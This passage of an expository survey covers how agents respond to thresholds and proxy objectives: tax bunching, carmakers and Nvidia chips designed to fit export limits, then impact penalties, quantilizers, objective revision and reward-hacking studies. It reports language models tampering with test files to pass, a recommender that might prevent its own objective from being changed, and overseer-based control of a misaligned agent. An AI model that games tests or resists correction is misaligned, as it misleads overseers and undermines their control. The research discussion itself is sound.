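It also helps to explain the last row. The middle tax lowers the share that people keep by only about 10 percent. If wage earners had responded to it with the same elasticity as to the top tax, the excess would have been 0.16 instead of 0.06. To rule out differences between the people at the two cutoffs as the explanation, Chetty and colleagues followed those who moved from near the top cutoff to near the middle one within two years. The same people had an excess of 0.54 at the top cutoff and 0.06 at the middle one. A small change in tax apparently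 isn't worth the trouble of changing jobs, or even of learning where the cutoff is. In a survey of Danish union members, respondents knew the top cutoff better than the middle one, but only 11 percent of those asked replied.

Some people bunch at a tax threshold that doesn't apply to them. Danish teachers with more than 20,000 kroner in deductions don't start paying the top tax until their salaries are at least that far above the usual cutoff, but their salaries still bunch at the usual cutoff. Unions and employers negotiate pay for the whole profession, and the standard contract suits the majority of teachers, who have few deductions. An agent at a boundary may therefore not have chosen to be there, because someone else may have designed its options around the boundary.

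### People who earn more and keep less

People lose little by ignoring a kink, so small obstacles can hide a large underlying response. If the true elasticity were 0.5, a person who ignored the Danish top tax would lose about 2 percent of consumption. *Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions* (2012) finds that people typically lose less than 1 percent of earnings by ignoring the tax changes that economists have studied. After allowing for such obstacles, the paper estimates an elasticity of 0.33 for how much employed people work, compared with the 0.01 implied by bunching at the Danish threshold.

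Pakistan's income tax gives a more direct measure of these obstacles. Each bracket's rate applied to the taxpayer's whole income, so every cutoff was a notch. Using records of everyone who filed an income tax return from 2006 to 2008, Kleven and Waseem found large, sharp bunches just below the notches and fewer people than expected just above them. Yet about 90 percent of the wage earners who would have been in the dominated ranges without the notch were still there, as were 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed.

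Kleven and Waseem correct the estimates using taxpayers who stay in the dominated range, where moving down to the cutoff would raise their after-tax income. If a share *a* of taxpayers in that range does not move, the observed bunch contains only 1 − *a* of those who would have moved without obstacles. Dividing by 1 − *a* gives the bunch without obstacles, which is 10 times the observed size for wage earners and 2 to 5 times for the self-employed. This is probably an underestimate, because people further above the cutoff gain less by moving. A larger share of them should therefore fail to move than in the dominated range.

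Even after the correction, the elasticities are only about 0.1 to 0.3 for the self-employed, and lower for wage earners. The bunches are large because notches create strong incentives. A 2008 reform confirmed this. It let wage earners choose between the old schedule and one with kinks, whichever cost them less. Bunching at the removed notches disappeared, and the new kinks produced no statistically significant bunching.

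Taxpayers with more filing experience were less likely to be in a dominated range, and those who had been in one before were more likely to be in one again. Kleven and Waseem conclude that many people misunderstood the tax or didn't know about the notch.

Testing a rule on inattentive agents can understate its effect on attentive ones. A government that looked only at the raw bunching among Pakistani wage earners would conclude that the notches barely affected them. If an accountant or a piece of software started choosing their incomes, the same notches could have about ten times the effect. The results also show that whether real agents move to the boundary depends on how much they gain, how much control they have and whether they know where the boundary is.

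### Firms and cars

In France, many labor laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied the population of French firms between 1995 and 2007. They added the laws to a model by Robert Lucas in which more talented managers run larger firms. In their model, a manager who would otherwise choose a size slightly above the threshold may stay below it to avoid the cost of the laws.

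Garicano and colleagues use the sizes that firms chose to estimate that the laws cost firms as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labor would. For a firm with 60 equally paid employees, that is about 1.4 salaries. The estimate resembles a shadow price, since it measures what firms would give up to escape the laws. It doesn't depend on what firms say about their costs, which they have a reason to exaggerate when they lobby against a regulation.

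Carmakers have more control over their products than most workers have over their pay. The US Gas Guzzler Tax penalizes cars with low fuel economy and rises in steps, so a car rated at 22.4 miles per gallon can be taxed differently from one rated at 22.5. Sallee and Slemrod (2012) found in *Car notches* that carmakers manipulated fuel economy ratings precisely enough to just qualify for better treatment, both under this tax and on the mandatory fuel economy labels. Slemrod told the trade magazine R&D World that a manufacturer may want to "marginally re-engineer its cars so as to just qualify" for a better category.

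Japan's fuel economy standards were less strict for heavier cars, and the required level changed in steps as weight increased. A carmaker could therefore comply by making a car more efficient or slightly heavier. Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, used bunching to show that cars became heavier in response. In an earlier version, they report that 10 percent of Japanese vehicles bunched at the weight steps, and estimate that the extra weight caused $1,500 of harm to other people for each car affected, or $700 million a year. The important threshold here was the weight at which an easier fuel limit began, rather than the limit itself, and moving to that weight worked against the purpose of the rule.

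### What a bunch doesn't reveal

Estimating an elasticity from a bunch requires knowing how many people would otherwise have been just above the cutoff. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017) argue in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* that a kink can't provide this number. People who remain above the cutoff also earn less because of the higher rate, so their incomes fill the range the bunchers left and there is no gap to measure.

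Suppose there are 8,100 extra people at a cutoff. If there would otherwise have been 10 people per krone of income just above it, the bunchers came from as far as 810 kroner away. With only one person per krone, they came from as far as 8,100 kroner away, and the elasticity is about ten times as large. The observed incomes can fit either case. Blomquist and colleagues conclude that economists cannot infer the elasticity from the size of a bunch unless they assume something about the shape of the hidden distribution, as the Danish study does with its smooth curve. Economists can instead compare different tax schedules, provided that people's preferences stay the same.

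The objection is correct, but the bunches are still good evidence that people respond to thresholds. They are weaker evidence of how strongly people respond. A tenfold drop in the number of people exactly at a tax cutoff would be strange, particularly if the cutoff moves every year, while a drop of a third over a wide range is easier to believe.

Another difficulty is that the data usually contain reported quantities. Saez shows that a simple model of tax evasion can explain why only the self-employed bunched at the American tax credit. Their reported earnings may have moved to the kink while their work stayed the same. The Danish bunch is probably different, because employers report wages directly to the tax authority and an audit study found almost no evasion on wages. Chetty and colleagues found an excess of 0.68 in wages alone, and shifting pay into pensions explained little of it. They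 couldn't rule out that workers took part of their pay in a form the data don't show, such as a better office. Kleven and Waseem estimate that about two-thirds of the response among wage earners in Pakistan was real.

When agents bunch just inside a limit, a designer knows that the measurement responded to the rule, but needs a second source of data to tell whether the behavior behind it changed.

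### Chips designed to export limits

US export controls on AI chips set similar thresholds for a few firms with a great deal of control over what they make. The rules of October 2022 required a license to sell China any chip that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The performance measure multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a performance of 4,992 and a transfer rate of exactly 600. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but a transfer rate of 400. It also cut the newer H100's transfer rate from 900 to 400 to make the H800.

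In October 2023 the government dropped the condition on transfer rates and tightened the limits on processing performance, which brought both new chips under the controls. The new limit for a large chip of this type was 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a performance of 2,368, about 1.3 percent below the limit. The rules also limited performance per square millimeter to 3.2 for a chip in this range, and the H20 had about 2.9.

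The transfer rate, which no longer counted, went back up to 900 gigabytes per second. The H20 could also read its memory faster than the original H100, at 4 terabytes per second against about 3.4. Running a trained language model depends heavily on memory speed, so the H20 was more useful for that purpose than its processing performance suggests.

There are too few of these chips to fit a curve to their distribution. But in one respect they are better evidence than tax data, because the chips Nvidia built without the limits, the A100 and H100, can be compared directly with the Chinese versions to see which specifications it lowered and by how much.

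The government responded by changing the threshold again in April 2025, requiring a license for the H20 and any chip that matched its memory or transfer speeds. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mostly for unsold stock and purchase commitments. By August 2025 the government had agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue, replacing a ban with a fee. In January 2026 it opened case-by-case review to much faster chips, with performance below 21,000 and memory speed below 6.5 terabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, at about 15,800 and 4.8, is well inside both limits, but Nvidia designed it for the world market, so it isn't an example of bunching.

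AI laws also set thresholds for training computation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and recent laws in California and New York use 10²⁶. The extra duties start all at once, so the thresholds are notches, and a developer whose planned training run is slightly over one has a reason to shrink it.

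The public data are too limited to show whether developers do this. Many don't publish the amount of computation they used, and outside estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations could be estimated at anywhere from 4.5 × 10²⁴ to 1.8 × 10²⁵, which would spread any bunch across both sides of the European threshold. There are also few models of this size, compared with the millions of tax returns in Denmark. Regulators could in principle collect exact figures, but the AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission only when a model reaches the threshold, so they don't have to report the models that would bunch just below it.

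## Limiting change, limiting optimization and revising the objective

A limit on transfer rates or vehicle weight restricts only that quantity, so an agent can respond by changing something else. A designer who can't list everything that matters could instead limit how much the agent changes the world, limit how hard it optimizes, or keep revising its objective as results come in.

### Holding the omitted attributes still

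Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an agent that must leave every omitted attribute at its starting value. The designer scores the remaining attributes by true utility, with the omitted ones fixed at their starting values. They prove (Proposition 2) that the proxy score then equals true utility in every state the agent can reach, because the two could differ only if an omitted attribute changed.

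Holding quality and well-being at 5 makes the click-maximizing recommender stop at (7.07, 5, 5) instead of continuing to (10, 0, 0). True utility at (7.07, 5, 5) is 17.07, only 0.25 below the maximum of 17.32.

The loss is small because the starting point was good. From (1, 1, 1), the same recommender would end at (9.90, 1, 1), with a true utility of 11.90, which is far above the initial 3 but far below 17.32. The restriction doesn't correct bad weights either. If the proxy is 10x + y and only well-being is held at 5, the recommender moves from (5, 5, 5) to (8.62, 0.86, 5), and true utility falls slightly to 14.48.

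This rule protects everything the designer forgot, whereas a minimum on quality protects only quality. But the agent has to avoid changing things that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a fundamentally difficult problem. The designer needs a general measure of change and a baseline to measure it from.

### Penalties for impact

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed giving an AI the objective

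u − μ · R,

where u is its task, R measures its impact on the world and μ is the penalty weight. Their baseline is the world in which the AI never switched on. One of their measures of R uses millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is then the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of their values. Nobody needs to care about these variables. The hope is that an AI could hardly gain great power without disturbing some of them.

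The weight μ is hard to set. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that if a designer starts with a μ so large that the AI does nothing, and lowers it to get useful behavior, the AI may go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. Suppose a modest plan scores 4 on the task with an impact of 5, and a drastic plan scores 10 with an impact of 10. Above a weight of 1 the AI does nothing, and below 1 it chooses the drastic plan, so no weight selects the modest plan, just as no weight selected policy C.

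Armstrong and Levinstein recommend capping u at a level the AI can easily come close to. If the modest plan scored 9 out of 10, the AI would choose it at any weight between 0.2 and 1.8. They also point out that there may be no safe weight, because the mere fact that an AI did something could affect policy and research for years.

One proposed workaround uses two AIs to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each AI computes one coordinate and assumes that the other AI is off. If that were true, the laser would miss, so each AI rates its own output as harmless, yet together they hit the asteroid. The arrangement fails if either AI can observe that the other is running.

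### What counts as a change

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues used small simulated worlds to show how the choice of baseline can create bad incentives.

- **The starting state.** An agent crosses a sushi restaurant where a dish on a conveyor belt is about to reach a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to prevent it.
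- **A world where the agent never acts.** An agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so after collecting the reward it puts the vase back on the belt.
- **A world where the agent skips only its latest action.** The penalty counts each effect once, when the agent causes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing its work. To catch delayed effects, the designer has to simulate what happens next both with and without the action.

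The designer must also choose how to measure distance from the baseline. A simple test is whether the agent can still return to it, but this gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead use *relative reachability*, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state. Three vases have eight combinations of broken and intact. Breaking one vase puts four of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking all three puts seven out of reach, for a penalty of 0.875. The penalty rises with the damage, though the first vase adds more than the other two together.

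*Attainable utility preservation* gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalizes any change in how well it could pursue each of them. If there is one auxiliary goal for each intact vase, the penalty is proportional to the number of broken vases. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) argues that an agent that keeps its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will often keep its ability to pursue the correct one, even though nobody has specified it. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), agents in several gridworlds behaved cautiously and still did their tasks even when the auxiliary goals were random.

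Krakovna and colleagues found that relative reachability and attainable utility, with the third baseline, both avoided the bad incentives the researchers tested for. They don't claim to have found every bad incentive.

These measures may offer little protection against harm that the agent could undo. The click-maximizing recommender can return from (10, 0, 0) to (5, 5, 5) at any time, so no state becomes unreachable. If relative reachability ignores how long a return takes, the penalty is 0 all the way to (10, 0, 0). A version that discounts distant states penalizes reversible changes, but the penalty depends on how long it takes to reach other states, which may have little to do with how much people mind the changes.

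*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lists three limitations of attainable utility preservation. The designer has to compute the best achievable score on every auxiliary goal, has no principled way to choose the penalty weight, and gets no guarantee about how often violations occur. The paper's method replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller language models. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default, such as doing nothing.

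The method also keeps adjusting the penalty weight while the agent runs, much as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do for constrained problems. After each action, it takes the loss, which is between 0 and 1, subtracts the target violation rate, and adds a fixed multiple of the result to the weight. If a high enough weight always makes the agent behave safely, the long-run violation rate can't exceed the target, whatever situations the agent meets.

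In tests on software tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent, and violation rates came close to the targets. The penalty weight keeps adapting, unlike one calibrated once for a single agent. But someone has to detect each violation after it happens, so the method suits frequent, recoverable mistakes better than a single disaster. At least one overseer also has to score a harmful action differently from the default, or the action carries no penalty at any weight.

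### Choosing at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor proposed limiting the optimization itself. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes her *quantilizer*. The designer supplies a trusted distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. The quantilizer ranks the actions by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q.

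The bound on harm follows from the definition:

1. Actions in the top fraction become 1/q times as likely as they were in the trusted distribution, and all others drop to 0. (An action on the borderline may rise by less.)
2. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely.
3. So the probability of harm, and the average amount of harm, rise by at most a factor of 1/q.

If harm has a probability of one in a million under the trusted distribution, its probability is at most one in ten thousand under a quantilizer with q = 0.01. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful. Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

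Suppose the recommender's trusted rankings always use the whole budget, spread clicks evenly between 0 and 10, and split the rest of the budget equally between quality and well-being.

| Fraction q | Average clicks | Average true utility | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 5 | 16.11 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.7 | 6.5 | 16.40 | 1 in 700,000 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 13.65 | 1 in 100,000 |
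| 0.01 | 9.95 | 11.28 | 1 in 10,000 |

Mild selection helps slightly, but strong selection brings back most of the damage. The bound holds in every row, but it protects against harms that are rare under the trusted distribution. The rankings with the most clicks often neglect well-being, so the quantilizer often chooses one that does.

Developers do something similar when they generate N answers from a language model and keep the one with the highest score, which makes no answer more than N times as likely as before. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that if the true rewards of answers follow a bell curve, even a perfect judge gains at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations. The best of 100 answers is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. Going from 100 to 10,000 answers therefore adds about 1.3 standard deviations but multiplies the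 bound on harm by 100.

If scores follow a bell curve, a designer loses little by avoiding extreme selection. The loss is much greater when the best action is rare and far better than the rest, because a quantilizer can make any action, good or bad, at most 1/q times more likely. If people would find the cure for a disease once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would find it at most once in ten million.

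MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires three particular steps in a row, and people take each of them 1 percent of the time, so the disaster has a probability of one in a million. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately with q = 0.01 could take all three every time if each has the highest proxy score. Choosing among whole plans restores the bound, but the designer then needs a trusted distribution over those plans.

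*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises three further objections to quantilizers. It is unclear where a trusted distribution would come from. Lowering q appears to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning. A quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined when quantilizing is the best choice. The model splits true utility into the proxy and a hidden remainder, and assumes that the demonstrators lose at most k on average from the hidden part. If the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer loses at most k/q from it, and for some choice of q no other strategy has a better guarantee. If the hidden part has a lower limit but no upper one, either imitating the demonstrators or fully optimizing the proxy has the better guarantee.

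Carey then tested quantilizers in two control tasks and a pinball game. They earned more true reward than the full optimizers in all three. They clearly outperformed plain imitation in only one control task, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two environments. Only the pinball game met the conditions for the guarantee, and the quantilizers there only approximated the ideal because they learned from 380 recorded games.

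### How much a safe objective would have to contain

A designer wouldn't need to limit optimization if the objective were good enough. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy calculate a lower bound on the information such an objective must contain. Their agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the best expected outcome according to a proxy the designer fixed in advance. True reward lies between −1 and 1.

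They compare two uninformed starting points. An agent that knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies still. A very capable agent that maximizes an arbitrary reward may rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. They assume that the capable agent's true reward is close to 0, well below the useless agent's, and call a result catastrophic if its true reward is below a threshold V between the two.

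Their Theorem 1 states that a proxy that avoids catastrophe must contain at least

(1/p) · D

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one specified outcome, averaged over possible environments. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability v, where v is slightly above the average reward from maximizing an arbitrary objective. D is large if good outcomes are rare. The factor 1/p arises because any particular good outcome is probably out of reach, so the proxy has to cover a long list of alternatives.

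With V = 0.5 and v = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is not prohibitive. Marklund and his coauthors get far larger figures by assuming that one safe outcome takes terabytes to specify and that the proxy must cover millions or billions of them. Their astronomical figure therefore depends on these estimates as well as on the theorem's formula.

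The theorem also assumes that the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of any other. Human values don't fit this assumption, since someone who objects to one blackout will object to a similar one. Theorem 2 therefore lets all the outcomes in a group share one reward, and p becomes the probability of reaching a group. According to the paper, this hardly changes p if similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But if the groups are so broad that a capable agent can nearly always reach a good one, 1/p falls towards 1 and the bound becomes weak. Both theorems also assume that whether the agent can reach an outcome is independent of how good that outcome is.

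Their Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent with limited capabilities that starts from the best uninformed policies and is penalized for drifting away from them. As long as those policies sometimes differ in true value, some proxy and some degree of optimization do better than the uninformed policies, however little information the designer supplies. The recommender followed the same pattern, with q = 0.7 doing better than both imitation and stronger selection.

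This proves that a suitable proxy and amount of optimization exist but doesn't identify them, and the guaranteed improvement may be tiny. The authors acknowledge that constraining an agent also limits the good it can do. They suggest updating the objective while the agent works, through feedback and questions to the designer, but leave the conditions under which this would prevent catastrophe to future research.

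### Changing the objective along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove results about revising the objective in their own model. At regular intervals, a person looks at the state of the world and either switches the agent off, keeps its proxy objective or gives it a new one.

This alone does not guarantee any gain, because the agent might destroy a very large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny amount of a rewarded one before the first inspection. The best guaranteed gain is therefore 0, which the person gets by switching the agent off immediately (Proposition 3).

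To rule out such waste, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an *efficient* agent. It never moves to a state if it could reach another with at least as high a proxy score by changing at least one attribute less and none more. An efficient agent may still reduce well-being, but only to gain more of what the proxy rewards.

Theorem 3 in their paper then uses each attribute's sensitivity, the true utility gained per unit of budget. The person puts the attributes with the highest sensitivities into the proxy and scores them by true utility, with all others fixed at their current values. Near the current state, any gain in the proxy also raises true utility, because the agent moves budget from attributes where it yields less true utility to attributes where it yields more.

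Suppose the state is (9, 4, 1), with a true utility of 14, and the proxy can include only one attribute. The sensitivities are 0.056 for clicks, 0.125 for quality and 0.5 for well-being, so the person chooses well-being. Suppose the agent raises well-being by using the 2 unused units of the budget and then taking from quality. True utility rises to 15.16 at (9, 3.08, 3.08). If nobody stops the agent there, quality falls to 0, well-being reaches 4.36 and true utility drops to 13.36, below where it started.

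The person therefore has to intervene before the agent leaves the safe neighborhood. Proposition 4 guarantees improvement between inspections if the agent moves slowly enough to stay inside it. The guarantee also stops applying at (9, 3.08, 3.08), because quality and well-being have equal sensitivities there and neither is the single best choice. A proxy that could include both could keep reducing clicks.

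Proposition 5 combines revision with the rule against changing omitted attributes. In each round, the person puts the most and least sensitive attributes into the proxy and holds the others fixed, which leads to the best possible state. From (5, 5, 5), where all three sensitivities are equal, the person can begin with any two attributes because part of the budget is unused.

| Round | Proxy | Held fixed | Outcome | True utility |
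|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | (5, 5, 5) | 15 |
| 1 | x + y | z | (6.12, 6.12, 5) | 17.25 |
| 2 | x + z | y | (5.59, 6.12, 5.59) | 17.30 |
| 3 | y + z | x | (5.59, 5.86, 5.86) | 17.32 |

After three rounds the recommender is within 0.005 of the maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume here that true utility is concave and the cost function is convex. Without these assumptions, a series of small improvements could stop at a local maximum below the global one.

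Revision loses almost nothing in this example, but the person must know about all the attributes to rank them by sensitivity, and the second round is impossible if nobody can write well-being into a proxy. The method therefore reduces how many attributes a designer must specify at once, but the designer still has to notice each one. The speed limit also means that an agent that finishes in an hour what people need a month to judge would have to wait for them.

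The person must also remain able to intervene. A recommender that maximizes clicks will get fewer clicks if somebody switches its objective to well-being, so preventing the switch serves its current objective. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) presents an agent design that accepts correction in simulations of several toy universes, and proves that the agent accepts correction in a broad range of universes that meet certain constraints.

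Even a cooperative agent may have done irreparable damage by the time its objective is revised. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* treats choosing a reward as a repeated game, in which the designer corrects the objective after seeing the results. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue other goals leaves room for these corrections to work. Limiting irreversible change and revising the objective therefore work better together, because the limit keeps later revisions useful, and revisions can recover some of the performance lost to the limit.

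## Trained systems that do not maximize exactly

Almost every result so far assumes an agent that finds the best permitted outcome under its patched objective. When developers train a neural network, an algorithm instead uses the objective to make many small adjustments to the network's parameters. The trained network then acts without the objective, and its behavior is not guaranteed to earn the highest possible score.

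### Why training can miss its objective

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give the name *Objective Satisfaction Assumption* to the common belief that training produces a system that satisfies its objective. They divide the shortfall between a trained network and the best possible one into three errors, none of which can be negative:

- *Approximation error*: a network of limited size can't represent every behavior, so the best one may be out of reach.
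- *Estimation error*: training uses a finite sample of situations, which differs from the situations the network will meet.
- *Optimization error*: the algorithm stops before it finds the best network for that sample.

The assumption holds only if all three errors are 0, and in practice none of them is. A single misclassified photo is enough to refute the assumption, but that doesn't show a designer how large the shortfall is. Estimation error probably matters most for patches, because it changes what the network learns. Maier and colleagues mention an image model that learned to recognize insects in natural surroundings. It may fail against other backgrounds because it associated leaves with insects. A penalty can go wrong in the same way. If most of the harmful videos in the training sample have red titles, a recommender may learn to avoid red titles.

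Maier and colleagues also argue that the gap between a proxy and what its designer wants will plausibly do harm under strong optimization. They rely on theorems by El-Mhamdi and coauthors, which suggest that the outcome depends on whether extreme errors in the proxy are more common than extremely good results. Suppose the quality of a language model's answers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A reward model scores answers correctly, except that one in 1,000 contains a glitch and scores 100 whatever its quality. The developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

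| Answers generated | Chance of keeping a glitch | Average quality of the answer kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 0 |

Nobody can measure such errors in advance for a general-purpose system, so Maier and colleagues call for a limit on how hard developers optimize. Not knowing the errors justifies caution, but it isn't evidence that they are large. Their two arguments also partly conflict, because if training can't reliably instill the intended goal, it may not reliably instill extreme pursuit of the proxy either.

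### Measuring overoptimization

Researchers can measure where optimization starts to do harm by using a model in place of human judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked its score from the gold model.

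The gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized model and the original one. When the developer keeps the best of n answers, the gain in gold score is close to

d · (α − β · d),

and under reinforcement learning it is close to

d · (α − β · ln d).

The constants α and β depend on the small reward model and on the method. The first gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to 0 at twice that distance. The second returns to 0 at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

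Gao and colleagues note that their curves closely resemble those from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulations. The gold score peaked at almost the same amount of drift for a language model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, so the larger model didn't overoptimize more. Penalizing drift had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score reached at a given amount of drift, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

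*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline and might have worsened it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much the amount of comparison data matters. In their model, the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that a system trained on M comparisons, with a drift of at most K, gains at most

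σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, the limit set by the data is 4.2σ for 3,000 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so a hundred times as much data raises it by only about a quarter. With 3,000 comparisons, a drift beyond 8.7 can't raise the limit any further. A designer who sets a penalty on drift therefore needs to know how much data the reward model learned from.

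Aouad and colleagues ran experiments with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The best gold score rose almost exactly with √(ln M), though for the smallest reward model ln M fitted nearly as well. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so they have not yet tested the result on a language model that changes during training.

### Patches as rules and patches as examples

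A maximizer takes a penalty into account even if it has never incurred one, but in training a penalty affects only behavior that occurs. Most batches of attempts contain no example of a rare violation, as the earlier calculation with batches of 100 showed, and the penalty has no effect in those batches. Similarly, a network that never finds a loophole gets no reward for using it, however large that reward would be.

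A penalty weight may also fail to produce the trade-off it is meant to set. Suppose missing a harmful video is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one. A classifier that reports true probabilities should block any video with more than a 10 percent chance of being harmful. The developer could instead count harmful examples nine times as heavily in training and block at a score of 50 percent. For a perfect learner, both methods block the same videos, because the weighting turns a true probability q into a score of 9q/(9q + 1 − q), which is 0.5 when q is 0.1.

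Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, points out that the equivalence fails in practice because developers also use regularization, which discourages extreme or complicated solutions and doesn't grow in step with the weights. Regularization can pull scores together until the network no longer separates videos that belong on opposite sides of the line, and no later adjustment can restore the distinction. Gans shows that under certain conditions it is better to train for accurate probabilities and apply the costs afterwards, provided that whoever applies them does it well.

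In the argument about the nearest unblocked strategy, a patch is a rule. The LessWrong post that predicted an AI would stay close to whatever its designers ban also proposes treating patches as examples. In the post, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so the designers forbid breaking white vases. The robot then breaks a blue one, and the list of rules grows. If the robot treated the bans as examples, it would infer from the first few that it shouldn't break vases.

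Learned patches could generalize better than the formal models predict, because a network uses the same parameters in many situations. An adjustment that makes one bad action less likely will often make similar actions less likely, including ones nobody listed. But many rules fit a handful of examples. The robot could learn to protect white objects, or vases in that room. If people issue the penalties by hand, it could learn to avoid whatever annoys them, which fits the examples as well as the intended rule does and may be just as simple to learn.

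### Training against exploits

The clearest test is *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model has to combine given numbers into a target. The model submits its solution in one file and the test that checks it in another, so it can pass by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files. The reward depends on passing, but the researchers can check exactly whether each answer is correct.

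Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to tamper. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2 percent that passed by cheating. After this fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tampered with up to 96 percent of the puzzles. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, tampering stayed near 0 and the model solved about 78 percent of the puzzles.

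They also tried penalties, which cut the reward for a tampered pass from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Failing earned nothing, so even under the largest penalty, a maximizer that could check its own arithmetic would still tamper whenever it could not solve a puzzle. But larger penalties reduced tampering more, which fits the idea that a penalty works as a training signal. Every penalty brought the tampering rate below 20 percent, and the model kept improving at the puzzles. Prohibitions in the prompt also reduced tampering, but the stricter version reduced correct solutions to zero.

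Both the exploit and the effect of the penalty spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, 3 percent of the original model's passing solutions exploited the visible tests. After training on the puzzles without a penalty, 38 percent did. With the largest penalty, 15 percent did, still about five times the original rate. On a second set of problems, the penalty cut the share from 14 to 3 percent. There the model copied expected answers into its code instead of overriding the test. A penalty on one kind of cheating therefore reduced another, which a literal rule against editing files would not have done.

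Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, added penalties during training. They trained a language model to reply to patients in counseling conversations, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. Every five steps, a second language model looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favor and could add one to a list. Each listed habit that appeared in a reply lowered its reward by 0.5.

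With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while the score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39. With the penalties, the benchmark score ended at 3.84. The model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmark, but the gap was similar with a different judge. Rare habits disappeared soon after the penalty was introduced, while the most common ones persisted at low rates. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew in both versions, towards about 60 percent without penalties. In the penalized version, this trend changed only when a penalty explicitly named the habit, so in this case the network didn't generalize from the earlier penalties.

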